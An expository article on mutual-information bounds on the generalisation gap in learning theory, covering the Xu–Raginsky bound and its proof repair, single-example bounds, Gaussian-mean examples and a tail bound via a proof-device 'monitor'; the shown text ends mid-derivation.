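# Mutual-information bounds on generalisation: tail probabilities and sample size

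## The learning set-up and the kinds of guarantee

Mutual-information bounds on generalisation are theorems of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of algorithms that learn from examples. They concern overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data because it has learned accidental features of that sample, and then does worse on new data. The bounds limit this gap in performance in terms of the information that the trained model carries about its training data. A model that carries none cannot have overfitted. One that carries a little cannot have overfitted much on average, and most of the difficulty comes from this guarantee holding only on average.

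### Data, algorithm and gap

Suppose a learning algorithm is used to build a spam filter. Each training example $Z_i$ is an email with its correct label, and the training set $S=(Z_1,\dots,Z_n)$ consists of $n$ independent draws from an unknown distribution $\mu$. The algorithm takes $S$ and returns an output $W$ (a "hypothesis"), here a rule for labelling emails. Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, treat the algorithm as a random map from $S$ to $W$. Each possible data set determines a probability distribution over outputs, from which $W$ is drawn. A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which all the probability is on one output.

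A loss function $\ell(w,z)$ scores rule $w$ on example $z$. For classification the usual choice is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one. Averaging the loss in two ways gives the two quantities that matter:

$$L_\mu(w)=\mathbb E_{Z\sim\mu}[\ell(w,Z)],\qquad L_S(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(w,Z_i).$$

The population risk $L_\mu(w)$ is the error rate on new emails, and the empirical risk $L_S(w)$ is the error rate on the training emails. The generalisation gap is $L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)$, so a positive gap means overfitting. We can compute the empirical risk, but not the population risk, because it depends on the unknown $\mu$. We can estimate the population risk with a held-out test set, or bound it from the training data alone by adding a bound on the gap to the empirical risk. The gap is random because the data are random and the algorithm may be randomised too.

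A very crude filter uses a single word out of 1,024 candidates and flags an email as spam exactly when that word appears. Suppose half of all emails are spam, and each email contains each word with probability 1/2, independently of the label and of the other words. Every rule then has a population risk of exactly 0.5. The algorithm receives 100 emails and returns the word with the fewest training errors. A given word makes 50 errors on average, with a standard deviation of 5, but the best of 1,024 words makes only about 34. The empirical risk is therefore about 0.34, and the gap of about 0.16 is due entirely to selection.

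### Measuring information

The basic quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution $P$ departs from a reference distribution $Q$:

$$D(P\|Q)=\mathbb E_{X\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(X)}{Q(X)}\right].$$

Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats, and one bit is $\log 2\approx0.69$ nats. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2024), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory*, compare a fair die with a loaded one that lands only on even numbers. The divergence of the loaded die from the fair one is $\log 2$, because each even number is twice as likely on the loaded die. The divergence of the fair die from the loaded one is infinite, because a single odd throw rules out the loaded die.

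Mutual information applies this divergence to a pair of random quantities. It compares their joint distribution with the one they would have if they were independent:

$$I(X;Y)=D(P_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_X\otimes P_Y).$$

It is zero exactly when $X$ and $Y$ are independent. A fair bit and a perfect copy of it share 0.693 nats; if the copy comes out wrong one time in ten, they share 0.368. When $Y$ takes at most $k$ values, the mutual information cannot exceed $\log k$. For the spam filter this gives $I(S;W)\le\log 1024\approx 6.93$ nats, or ten bits, about a training set that contains 102,500 bits. (It can also be infinite, for the same reason as with the dice.)

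Two rules do most of the work in later proofs, and Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, state both among their preliminaries. The chain rule splits information into instalments:

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=I(X_1;Y)+I(X_2;Y\mid X_1),$$

where the last term is the information that $X_2$ and $Y$ share once $X_1$ is known. Let $X_1$ and $X_2$ be fair bits and let $Y$ record whether they differ. The instalments are then 0 and $\log 2$: either bit alone is useless for guessing $Y$, and the two together settle it.

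By the data-processing inequality, $I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y)$ whenever $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$. For example, copying the noisy copy again, with one error in ten as before, reduces the mutual information with the original from 0.368 nats to 0.222. Similarly, rounding a model's weights, or publishing only its predictions, cannot increase the information about the training data.

### The benchmark: an output chosen without the data

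Some assumption has to keep the losses from being wild. The standard one is that the loss is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian, meaning that its tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$. Formally, for every fixed $w$ and every real $\lambda$,

$$\log\mathbb E\left[e^{\lambda(\ell(w,Z)-L_\mu(w))}\right]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Any loss with values in $[a,b]$ is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma=(b-a)/2$, so the 0–1 loss has $\sigma=1/2$. For a fixed rule, the exponential moments of the losses on independent examples multiply, so the empirical risk, which averages the losses over $n$ examples, is sub-Gaussian with the smaller parameter $\sigma/\sqrt n$.

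Suppose that someone picks the word before seeing any emails. Write $G$ for the gap. Markov's inequality, applied to $e^{\lambda G}$, gives $\mathbb P(G>\alpha)\le\exp(\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n-\lambda\alpha)$. The best choice of $\lambda$ is $n\alpha/\sigma^2$. Doubling the result to cover negative gaps as well yields Hoeffding's inequality:

$$\mathbb P\big(|L_\mu(w)-L_S(w)|>\alpha\big)\le 2e^{-n\alpha^2/2\sigma^2}.$$

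Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives the sample size that Xu and Raginsky use as their benchmark:

$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2}\log\frac2\delta.$$

With the 0–1 loss, 185 examples keep the gap within $\alpha=0.1$ except with probability $\delta=0.05$. Reducing $\delta$ fifty-fold to 0.001 raises the requirement only to 381. Learning theorists reserve the name "high-probability bound" for guarantees whose required sample size grows only logarithmically with $1/\delta$.

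The same argument covers a random $W$ that is independent of $S$. Conditional on $W=w$, the data still have their original distribution, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to $w$. If $W$ depends on $S$, conditioning on $W=w$ can change the distribution of the data, and the argument fails. For example, if the algorithm returned word 37, then word 37 happened to do well on these emails, and conditional on that fact the emails are no longer ordinary draws from $\mu$. The effect is large even in the toy case. With 100 emails, Hoeffding's inequality puts the probability of a gap of 0.16 or more at no more than 1.2% for a word fixed in advance, but the probability is about 60% for the word that the algorithm selects.

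One repair is to require that no rule in the collection has a large gap, so that it no longer matters which one the algorithm returns. With $k$ rules, the probability that at least one has a large gap is at most $k$ times the Hoeffding bound. This is the "union bound", and it changes $\log(2/\delta)$ to $\log(2k/\delta)$ in the sample-size formula. For 1,024 words, the number of examples rises from 185 to 531, which is tolerable, but the approach is impractical for neural networks. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues note that a model with $d$ parameters stored at 64-bit precision has up to $2^{64d}$ settings. At a million parameters, the same formula gives some 2.2 billion examples. The number is so large because the union bound counts every rule the algorithm could return, however rarely it returns it.

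### What a bound on the gap can mean

The weakest kind of guarantee limits the expected signed gap, $|\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]|$, averaged over both the data and the algorithm, so gaps of opposite sign cancel. For example, the spam filter could first count the spam in its training set, then return the best word, as before, if the count is even and the worst word, which makes about 66 errors in 100, if it is odd. The gap would then be about $+0.16$ or about $-0.16$, each with probability 1/2, and its average would be exactly zero. Yet in a typical run the training error would differ from the true error by about 16 percentage points, and half of the runs would overfit as much as before. Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2022), in *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds*, build a more extreme case, with an expected gap of exactly 0 and a gap of size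 at least 1/4 in at least half of all runs.

Taking the absolute value or the square before averaging stops the cancellation. In the example the expected absolute gap is about 0.16 and the expected squared gap about 0.026. In general

$$|\mathbb E[G]|\le\mathbb E|G|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E[G^2]},$$

so a bound on the squared gap also controls the signed one; Steinke and Zakynthinou call their squared version "qualitatively strictly stronger", at the price of somewhat worse constants. Both are still averages, and an average can stay small while a rare run goes very wrong.

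PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limit the gap averaged over the algorithm's own randomness, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $S$. They usually depend on the divergence between the algorithm's output distribution, the "posterior", and a reference distribution fixed without the data, the "prior". The average is just the gap itself when the algorithm is deterministic, but positive and negative gaps can again cancel when it is random. If the filter tosses a coin, rather than counting spam, to choose between the best word and the worst, then for almost every training set the gap averaged over the coin is within a few percentage points of zero, although each run is still off by about 16 points.

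A single-draw bound closes this loophole:

$$\mathbb P\big(|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|>\alpha\big)\le\delta,$$

with the probability taken over the data and the algorithm together. Somebody who trains one model once, and then uses it, needs this kind of statement. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds*, say as much about deep learning, where the usual product is one network from one run of a randomised procedure.

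Harutyunyan and colleagues rank the guarantees in roughly this order by how hard they are to prove, but the order is not a strict chain of implications. A bound on the expected absolute gap excludes the coin-tossing filter, which a PAC-Bayes bound can allow. Many PAC-Bayes bounds also hold for all posteriors at once, an advantage that single-draw bounds lack, as Hellström and colleagues point out. Even with a better proof, it is not always possible to convert a bound on an average into one that holds with high probability. In *Block-Sample MAC-Bayes Generalization Bounds*, Frey, Zhu and Gastpar (2026) study a family of bounds on the expected gap that measure dependence on blocks of the training data. They prove that even where these bounds shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, a PAC-Bayes bound of similar form with a logarithmic dependence on $1/\delta$ cannot in general shrink faster than $1/\log n$.

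### Where the approach came from

Mutual-information bounds on overfitting grew out of a concern about how scientists reuse data. Classical statistics assumes that analysts choose their analysis independently of the data. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, explains that this assumption fails when analysts reuse data and let earlier results guide later steps. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, modelled an analyst who looks at the data and then picks one of $m$ statistics to report. They bounded the bias of the reported value in terms of the mutual information between the choice and the values of the statistics. If the analyst chooses in advance, the mutual information and the bias are both zero. If the analyst reports the largest of $m$ independent Gaussian noise variables with standard deviation $\sigma$,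 the mutual information is $\log m$ and the bias is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$, so the bound is nearly exact in this case. Choosing the variable with the largest sample variance and reporting its sample mean creates no bias for independent Gaussian data, because the sample variance is independent of the sample mean. Xu and Raginsky extended the method to learning algorithms with infinitely many possible outputs, basing their bounds on the mutual information between the whole data set and the output. They also bounded the probability of a large generalisation gap, which Russo and Zou had not done.

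Older theory used measures such as the VC dimension and uniform stability. The VC dimension (after Vapnik and Chervonenkis) is the size of the largest set of inputs that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For binary classification, a finite VC dimension guarantees small gaps for every rule in the class under every distribution. It depends only on the class. If one of the 1,024 words did predict spam with 90% accuracy, the algorithm would return that word almost every time and $I(S;W)$ would fall to nearly zero, but the VC dimension would not change. Uniform stability is a property of the algorithm. It limits how much the loss on any example can change when one training example changes, in the worst case over data sets. The spam filter fails this test completely, because replacing one email can make the algorithm choose a different word and so turn a correct label into a wrong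 one. Mutual information depends on both the algorithm and the data distribution, so it can be small where worst-case measures are large. Frey and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of this dependence for their own bounds, which is that a user may be unable to compute the bound without some knowledge of the distribution.

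## Bounding the average gap

Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a rule chosen without using the data. The standard way to handle a rule selected using the data is a change of measure. This method first analyses the gap when the data and the output are independent, where Hoeffding-style estimates still hold, and then adds a term for their dependence. With a suitable change-of-measure inequality, that term is the mutual information $I(S;W)$.

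### The decoupling lemma

The tool is the Donsker–Varadhan formula. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$, and any function $F$ for which $\mathbb E_Q[e^F]$ is finite,

$$\mathbb E_P[F]\le D(P\|Q)+\log\mathbb E_Q[e^{F}].$$

Hellström and colleagues give a short proof. Reweight $Q$ by $e^F$ to get a new distribution $G(x)=Q(x)e^{F(x)}/\mathbb E_Q[e^F]$. Writing out the divergence of $P$ from $G$ gives

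$$D(P\|G)=D(P\|Q)-\mathbb E_P[F]+\log\mathbb E_Q[e^F],$$

and a divergence is never negative. Equality holds when $P=G$, which happens when $F$ is the log-likelihood ratio $\log(P/Q)$ up to a constant. For a numerical check, let $P$ be the loaded die that lands only on even numbers, let $Q$ be the fair die, and let $F$ be 3 on even numbers and 0 on odd ones. The left-hand side is 3 and the right-hand side is 3.05.

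Xu and Raginsky apply the formula to a pair of dependent variables $X$ and $Y$. Let $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ have the same individual distributions as $X$ and $Y$ but be independent of each other, and suppose that $f(\bar X,\bar Y)$ is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian. Take $P$ to be the joint distribution of $X$ and $Y$, $Q$ the product of their marginals, and $F=\lambda f$ for some real number $\lambda$. Then $D(P\|Q)$ is $I(X;Y)$ by definition, so

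$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[f(X,Y)]\le I(X;Y)+\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda f(\bar X,\bar Y)}\big].$$

The sub-Gaussian assumption takes care of the last term:

$$\log\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda f(\bar X,\bar Y)}\big]\le\lambda\,\mathbb E[f(\bar X,\bar Y)]+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Write $\Delta=\mathbb E[f(X,Y)]-\mathbb E[f(\bar X,\bar Y)]$ for the effect of the dependence on the average of $f$. Combining the two lines, and dividing by a positive $\lambda$, gives

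$$\Delta\le\frac{I(X;Y)}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda\sigma^2}{2}.$$

A small $\lambda$ makes the first term large and a large $\lambda$ makes the second term large. The best choice is $\lambda=\sqrt{2I(X;Y)}/\sigma$, at which the two terms are equal. Negative values of $\lambda$ give the same limit on $-\Delta$, and the result is the decoupling lemma:

$$\big|\mathbb E[f(X,Y)]-\mathbb E[f(\bar X,\bar Y)]\big|\le\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(X;Y)}.$$

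To turn this into a statement about learning, let $X$ be the training set $S$, let $Y$ be the output $W$, and let $f$ be the empirical risk $L_S(W)$. Under the true joint distribution, the average of $f$ is the expected empirical risk. Under independence it is the expected population risk, because a rule chosen without the data does as well on them, on average, as on any other emails. So $|\Delta|$ is the size of the expected gap. Suppose for the moment that the empirical risk of an independent output is sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma/\sqrt n$. The lemma then gives Xu and Raginsky's bound:

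$$\big|\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2 I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

For the spam filter that picks the best of 1,024 words on 100 emails, $I(S;W)$ is at most 6.93 nats and $\sigma=1/2$, so the expected gap is at most 0.186. The true value is 0.161, so the bound is fairly tight given that it uses nothing about the filter except the number of words.

With a loss in $[0,1]$, the right-hand side simplifies to $\sqrt{I(S;W)/2n}$, so the bound depends only on the information per training example. At 0.02 nats per example the bound is 0.1, and at 2 nats it is 1, which is trivially true. Hellström and colleagues point out that the apparent $1/\sqrt n$ rate can mislead because $I(S;W)$ usually depends on $n$ as well, and the bound shrinks only if the information grows more slowly than $n$.

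### A flaw in the proof, and the repair

The theorem is correct, but the assumption made "for the moment" above does not follow from the theorem's own assumptions. Xu and Raginsky assume that the loss is $\sigma$-sub-Gaussian for each fixed rule $w$, which makes $L_S(w)$ sub-Gaussian with parameter $\sigma/\sqrt n$. They then wrongly conclude that the same holds when an independent random $\bar W$ replaces $w$.

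*Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for SGLD via Data-Dependent Estimates* (Negrea, Haghifam and colleagues, 2019) gives a counterexample, which *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error* (Bu, Zou and Veeravalli, 2019) repeats. Let the loss be $\ell(w,z)=w+z$, with $z$ drawn from a standard Gaussian. For a fixed $w$, the loss is a shifted Gaussian, so it is 1-sub-Gaussian. But if $w$ is drawn from a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so heavy that it has no mean, then the loss has no mean either, and it lacks the exponential moments that the lemma requires.

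It would be easy to dismiss this as a problem with unbounded losses, but a version of it occurs with the 0–1 loss. Take two rules, one that is always right and one that is always wrong. The loss of each is constant, so $\sigma=0$. If a coin toss picks the rule, the empirical risk is 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 1/2, and collecting more data does not reduce it. The average over $n$ examples does not help because all $n$ losses share the same random rule. (One of Hellström and colleagues' derivations divides by $n$ in the same unjustified way, although their separate proof for losses in $[0,1]$ is sound.)

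Negrea and colleagues trace the error to a missing term. For independent $\bar S$ and $\bar W$, the correct calculation gives

$$\log\mathbb E\Big[e^{\lambda(L_{\bar S}(\bar W)-\mathbb E[L_\mu(\bar W)])}\Big]\le\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}+\log\mathbb E\Big[e^{\lambda(L_\mu(\bar W)-\mathbb E[L_\mu(\bar W)])}\Big].$$

The flawed argument keeps only the first term on the right. The second term measures how much the population risk varies across possible outputs, and it vanishes only if every output has the same population risk. As Negrea and colleagues remark, there would then be no purpose in learning from the data. The toy spam filter is such a case, since every word has a population risk of exactly 0.5. If one word were better than the others, the argument would fail for the filter too.

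The repair is to subtract the population risk of each rule before applying the Donsker–Varadhan formula. Instead of the empirical risk, use the centred function

$$g(s,w)=L_\mu(w)-L_s(w).$$

For every fixed $w$, this function has mean zero over the data, so $\mathbb E[e^{\lambda g(\bar S,w)}]\le e^{\lambda^2\sigma^2/2n}$. The right-hand side is the same for all $w$, and averaging over a random $\bar W$ leaves it unchanged. The Donsker–Varadhan formula with $F=\lambda g$ then gives

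$$\lambda\,\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]\le I(S;W)+\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2n}.$$

Choosing $\lambda=\sqrt{2nI(S;W)}/\sigma$ recovers the bound with the same constant, and a negative $\lambda$ of the same size again covers the other sign. The bound therefore holds without the intermediate claim. Negrea and colleagues also note that Russo and Zou's earlier proof, for finitely many rules, does not contain the flaw.

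### The expected absolute gap

The bound so far allows positive and negative gaps to cancel. Xu and Raginsky prevent this by adding the sign of the gap to the output. Let $G=L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)$, and let $R$ be $+1$ when $G\ge0$ and $-1$ otherwise, so that $|G|=RG$. Computing $R$ requires the unknown population risk, but $R$ is used only in the proof.

Now treat the pair $(W,R)$ as the output. By the chain rule,

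$$I(S;W,R)=I(S;W)+I(S;R\mid W)\le I(S;W)+\log2,$$

because $R$ takes only two values and so cannot carry more than one bit. For each fixed $w$ and $r$, the function $r(L_\mu(w)-L_S(w))$ has mean zero and is still $\sigma/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian, since changing the sign of a variable merely exchanges $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$ in the definition. The same argument as before therefore gives

$$\mathbb E\,|L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,(I(S;W)+\log2)}{n}}.$$

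So the $\log2$ is the price of one extra bit, the sign. (Xu and Raginsky's own proof again omits the centring, and the same repair works.)

Some extra term like this is unavoidable, because even a rule chosen without the data, for which $I(S;W)=0$, has a training error that fluctuates around its true error. For a single word and 100 emails, the mean absolute gap is about 0.040, and the bound gives 0.059. For the filter that selects the best word, the extra bit raises the bound from 0.186 to 0.195. The bound of 0.195 also holds for the filter that switches between the best word and the worst, whose gaps of about $\pm0.16$ cancel in the signed average.

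Xu and Raginsky present this as an improvement on Russo and Zou, whose bound on the absolute gap was $\sigma/\sqrt n+36\sqrt{2\sigma^2I/n}$. The improvement is large. For the spam filter, the older bound is 6.75, even though the gap cannot exceed 1.

In that formula, $I$ is the mutual information between $W$ and the list of all the rules' empirical risks. By the data-processing inequality, $I$ is at most $I(S;W)$. Xu and Raginsky's bounds on the signed and absolute gaps also hold with $I$ in place of $I(S;W)$. Xu and Raginsky mostly use $I(S;W)$ because it is easier to evaluate.

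### One training example at a time

A more serious problem is that $I(S;W)$ can be infinite. Lu, Frey and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* that this happens in particular when the data and the output are continuous and the algorithm is deterministic. The bound is then vacuous, even for algorithms that barely overfit.

Bu and colleagues avoid the problem by splitting up the gap before bounding it. The empirical risk is an average over examples, so the expected gap is an average too:

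$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E\big[L_\mu(W)-\ell(W,Z_i)\big].$$

The $i$-th term involves only the output and the single example $Z_i$. Apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to this pair, with the centred function $L_\mu(w)-\ell(w,z)$. This is the earlier argument with a training set of size one, so the term is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}$ in absolute value. Averaging over $i$ gives

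$$\big|\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]\big|\le\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2 I(W;Z_i)}.$$

The factor of $1/n$ no longer appears under the square root, so the bound shrinks as the sample grows only if the output carries less and less information about each individual example.

For independent examples, this single-example bound is never worse than the full-sample one. The proof has two steps. Write $Z_{<i}$ for the examples before the $i$-th. The chain rule splits the total information into instalments,

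$$I(S;W)=\sum_{i=1}^n I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{<i}),$$

and each instalment is at least as large as the corresponding single-example term:

$$I(W;Z_i\mid Z_{<i})=I(W,Z_{<i};Z_i)-I(Z_{<i};Z_i)=I(W,Z_{<i};Z_i)\ge I(W;Z_i).$$

The second equality holds because $Z_i$ is independent of the earlier examples. The inequality holds because adding $Z_{<i}$ to $W$ cannot reduce what the two together reveal about $Z_i$. Hence $\sum_i I(W;Z_i)\le I(S;W)$. The other step uses the concavity of the square root, which means that an average of square roots is at most the square root of the average:

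$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sqrt{2\sigma^2I(W;Z_i)}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^nI(W;Z_i)}\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2I(S;W)}{n}}.$$

This argument relies on the examples being independent. If all $n$ examples were copies of one email, each copy's mutual information with $W$ would equal $I(S;W)$, so the sum would be $n\,I(S;W)$ instead of at most $I(S;W)$.

A simplified version of the spam filter shows how much the concavity step can change the bound. This filter uses only the first of its 100 emails and returns a word chosen at random from those that label that email correctly. About half of the words do, so $I(W;Z_1)$ is about $\log 2$, and the output carries no information about the other 99 emails. The full-sample bound treats the information as if it were spread evenly over the sample and gives 0.059, while the single-example bound gives 0.0059. The true gap is 0.005, because the filter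 makes on average half an error fewer on the first email than on a new one, and the training error is averaged over 100 emails.

The improvement for the original filter comes from the chain-rule step. One email divides the words into roughly equal halves, those that label it correctly and those that do not. The selected word comes from the correct half with probability 0.66 instead of 0.5, which amounts to 0.053 nats of mutual information if the filter breaks ties at random. The single-example bound is therefore 0.162, just above the true gap of 0.161.

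One could also split the training set into blocks of several examples and bound the gap on each block. Hellström and colleagues cite earlier work by Harutyunyan and others showing that, for a wide family of such bounds, larger blocks never give a tighter bound. Within this family, blocks of one example are therefore the best choice for bounding the expected gap.

Single-example information is also easier to estimate. In a problem with $d$ features, $I(S;W)$ involves a data vector with $n(d+1)$ coordinates, whereas $I(W;Z_i)$ involves one with $d+1$. Bu and colleagues trained a two-class logistic regression with two features on 5,000 independent data sets and estimated $I(W;Z_i)$ from the resulting pairs of outputs and examples. The estimated bound fell with $n$ in much the same way as the measured gap. The experiment needed thousands of fresh data sets, so it is more useful for checking the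 theory than as a practical method.

### The Gaussian mean

Bu and colleagues compare the bounds on a very simple learning problem. The data are points in $d$ dimensions, drawn from a Gaussian with unknown mean $\theta$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. (Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the data, not the sub-Gaussian parameter of the loss.) The output $W$ is an estimate of $\theta$, the loss is the squared distance $\|w-z\|^2$, and the algorithm returns the sample mean, which minimises the empirical risk.

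The true gap takes two lines to compute. In each coordinate, a new point differs from the sample mean with variance $\sigma^2+\sigma^2/n$. A training point has pulled the mean slightly towards itself, so it differs from the mean with variance only $\sigma^2-\sigma^2/n$. Subtracting, and adding up the coordinates, gives

$$\mathbb E[L_\mu(W)-L_S(W)]=\frac{2\sigma^2d}{n}.$$

The mutual information $I(S;W)$ is nevertheless infinite. The chain rule splits it into one term per example, and the $i$-th term, conditioned on the earlier examples, is $\frac d2\log\frac{n-i+1}{n-i}$ nats. The first $n-1$ terms add up to $\frac d2\log n$. The last term is infinite because the sample mean and the first $n-1$ points determine the last point exactly.

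Taken alone, each example shares very little with the mean. In each coordinate the correlation between $W$ and $Z_i$ is $1/\sqrt n$, and two Gaussians with correlation $\rho$ share $-\frac12\log(1-\rho^2)$ nats. Therefore

$$I(W;Z_i)=\frac d2\log\frac{n}{n-1}\approx\frac{d}{2n}.$$

The sum over all $n$ examples is only about $d/2$.

One obstacle remains before this gives a bound. The squared loss is not sub-Gaussian with a common parameter for all $w$, since its variance grows without limit as $w$ moves away from $\theta$. Bu and colleagues therefore prove a more general version of their theorem, which replaces $\lambda^2\sigma^2/2$ by any suitable convex bound on the log-moments of the loss when $W$ and $Z$ are independent. The sample mean cannot have a negative expected gap, so only negative $\lambda$ matters, and on that side the squared loss is well behaved. With $s=\sigma^2(n+1)/n$,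 its log-moments are at most $ds^2\lambda^2$. Writing $t=-\lambda$, the expected gap is at most

$$\min_{t>0}\frac{I(W;Z_i)+ds^2t^2}{t}=2s\sqrt{d\,I(W;Z_i)}=\sigma^2d\,\frac{n+1}{n}\sqrt{2\log\frac n{n-1}}.$$

This bound is finite, but it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt n$, while the true gap shrinks as $1/n$. With $\sigma^2=d=1$ and 100 examples, the bound is 0.143 and the gap is 0.02, so the bound is about seven times too large. With 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.0141 and the gap is 0.0002, so the bound is about seventy times too large. Zhou, Tian and Liu (2020) returned to the example in *Individually Conditional Individual Mutual Information Bound on Generalization Error*. They called this the best known bound for the problem and observed that it matches the rate from the VC dimension.

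The infinity comes from the continuous data. Lu and colleagues consider the same algorithm on coin flips, where the sample mean can take only $n+1$ values, so $I(S;W)$ is finite. For 100 flips of a fair coin, the full-sample bound is 0.123 and the single-example bound is 0.050. The true gap is 0.005, so both bounds are valid but loose.

The square root does not always loosen the bound this much. In a second example from Bu and colleagues, the data are standard Gaussian points in the plane, the output is the direction of their average, and the loss is minus the inner product of that direction with a data point. Again $I(S;W)$ is infinite. The true gap is $\sqrt{\pi/2n}$. For large $n$, the information about one example is close to $\pi/4n$, so the single-example bound is also close to $\sqrt{\pi/2n}$.

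The difference arises because the Donsker–Varadhan formula is tight when the function put into it resembles the log-likelihood ratio of output and example. In the direction problem, this ratio is nearly proportional to the loss. For the Gaussian mean, Wu, Manton and colleagues (2023) calculate in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* that the ratio resembles the excess loss, $\|w-z\|^2-\|\theta-z\|^2$. They recover the $1/n$ rate by assuming that the excess loss, rather than the loss, is sub-Gaussian.

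### A bound on the expectation only

Bu and colleagues' bound applies only to the expected signed gap. They explain in a footnote that "generalization error" in their paper always means the average over data and algorithm. The restriction comes from the first step of the derivation, which writes the expected gap as an average of terms that each involve one example. Neither the absolute gap nor the event that the gap exceeds $\alpha$ decomposes this way.

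Adding the sign to the output, which worked for the whole data set, does not work for single examples. With the whole data set, the sign adds at most $\log2$ to the information once, and the factor $1/n$ makes this negligible. With single examples, the only general guarantee is that the sign adds at most $\log2$ to each of the $n$ information terms, and there is no $1/n$ under the square root to offset it. For the 0–1 loss, the resulting bound on the absolute gap could never fall below 0.589, however many examples there were. Harutyunyan and colleagues proved that no better argument can solve this problem, because single-example information does not, in general, control the probability of a large gap.

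## From the average to a tail probability: two derivations

Information about the whole training set does control the probability of a large gap. The quickest proof applies Markov's inequality to the bound on the expected absolute gap. Writing $I$ for $I(S;W)$ and $G$ for the gap,

$$\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)\le\frac{\mathbb E|G|}{\alpha}\le\frac1\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2(I+\log2)}{n}}.$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $n$ gives

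$$n=\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha^2\delta^2}\,(I+\log 2).$$

This result is poor even when the rule is chosen without the data, so that the mutual information is zero. With the 0–1 loss, $\alpha=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, the formula then requires 13,863 examples, whereas Hoeffding's inequality requires 185. Markov's inequality uses only the mean of $|G|$, so certifying a failure probability of $\delta$ requires bringing the mean below $\alpha\delta$. Because the bound on the mean shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, the factor of $\delta$ multiplies the required number of examples by $1/\delta^2$.

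### The monitor

Xu and Raginsky mention this route only for comparison. Their main tail theorem avoids the problem by considering many independent runs of the algorithm. If one run has a gap above $\alpha$ with probability more than $\delta$, then the largest gap among $1/\delta$ independent runs will probably be above $\alpha$. The mean of that largest gap therefore has to be compared with $\alpha$ rather than with $\alpha\delta$.

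The technique comes from Bassily, Nissim and colleagues (2015), in *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis*. They imagine a "monitor", an algorithm that simulates many runs and reports the worst. The monitor exists only in the proof, so it can use the true distribution $\mu$, which it needs to compute the gaps.

Suppose, for contradiction, that $\mathbb P(|G|>\alpha)>\delta$. Let $m=\lfloor1/\delta\rfloor$, draw $m$ independent training sets $S_1,\dots,S_m$ of $n$ examples each, and run the algorithm separately on each. For the spam filter with $\delta=0.05$, this means 20 filters, each trained on its own 100 emails. Call the outputs $W_1,\dots,W_m$ and their gaps $G_1,\dots,G_m$.

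The monitor finds the run $T$ with the largest absolute gap. It reports $T$, the output $W^*=W_T$, and the sign $R$ of the gap. By construction,

$$R\,\big(L_\mu(W^*)-L_{S_T}(W^*)\big)=\max_t|G_t|.$$

How much information does this report carry about the $m$ training sets? The runs are independent, so the outputs $W_1,\dots,W_m$ together carry exactly $mI$ nats. The monitor also looks at the data when it computes the empirical risks, so its report can reveal something that the outputs do not. But once we know all the outputs, the report can take only $2m$ values, one for each choice of run and sign, and this adds at most $\log(2m)$ nats. By the chain rule,

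$$I(S_1,\dots,S_m;\,W^*,T,R)\le mI+\log(2m).$$

Now apply the Donsker–Varadhan formula to the function

$$g(s_1,\dots,s_m;w,t,r)=r\,\big(L_\mu(w)-L_{s_t}(w)\big).$$

For fixed $w$, $t$ and $r$, this function depends on only one of the $m$ data sets. It has mean zero and is $\sigma/\sqrt n$-sub-Gaussian, however large $m$ is. The same argument as for the average gap then gives

$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_t|G_t|\Big]\le\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2\,(mI+\log(2m))}{n}}.$$

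(With $m=1$ this is the earlier bound on the expected absolute gap.)

The supposition makes the left-hand side large. At least one of the $m$ gaps exceeds $\alpha$ with probability greater than $1-(1-\delta)^m$, which is at least 1/2 for every $\delta$ and close to 0.63 when $\delta$ is small. The expected maximum is therefore more than $\alpha/2$. Since $m\le1/\delta$, the two estimates together give

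$$\frac\alpha2<\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\Big(\frac I\delta+\log\frac2\delta\Big)}.$$

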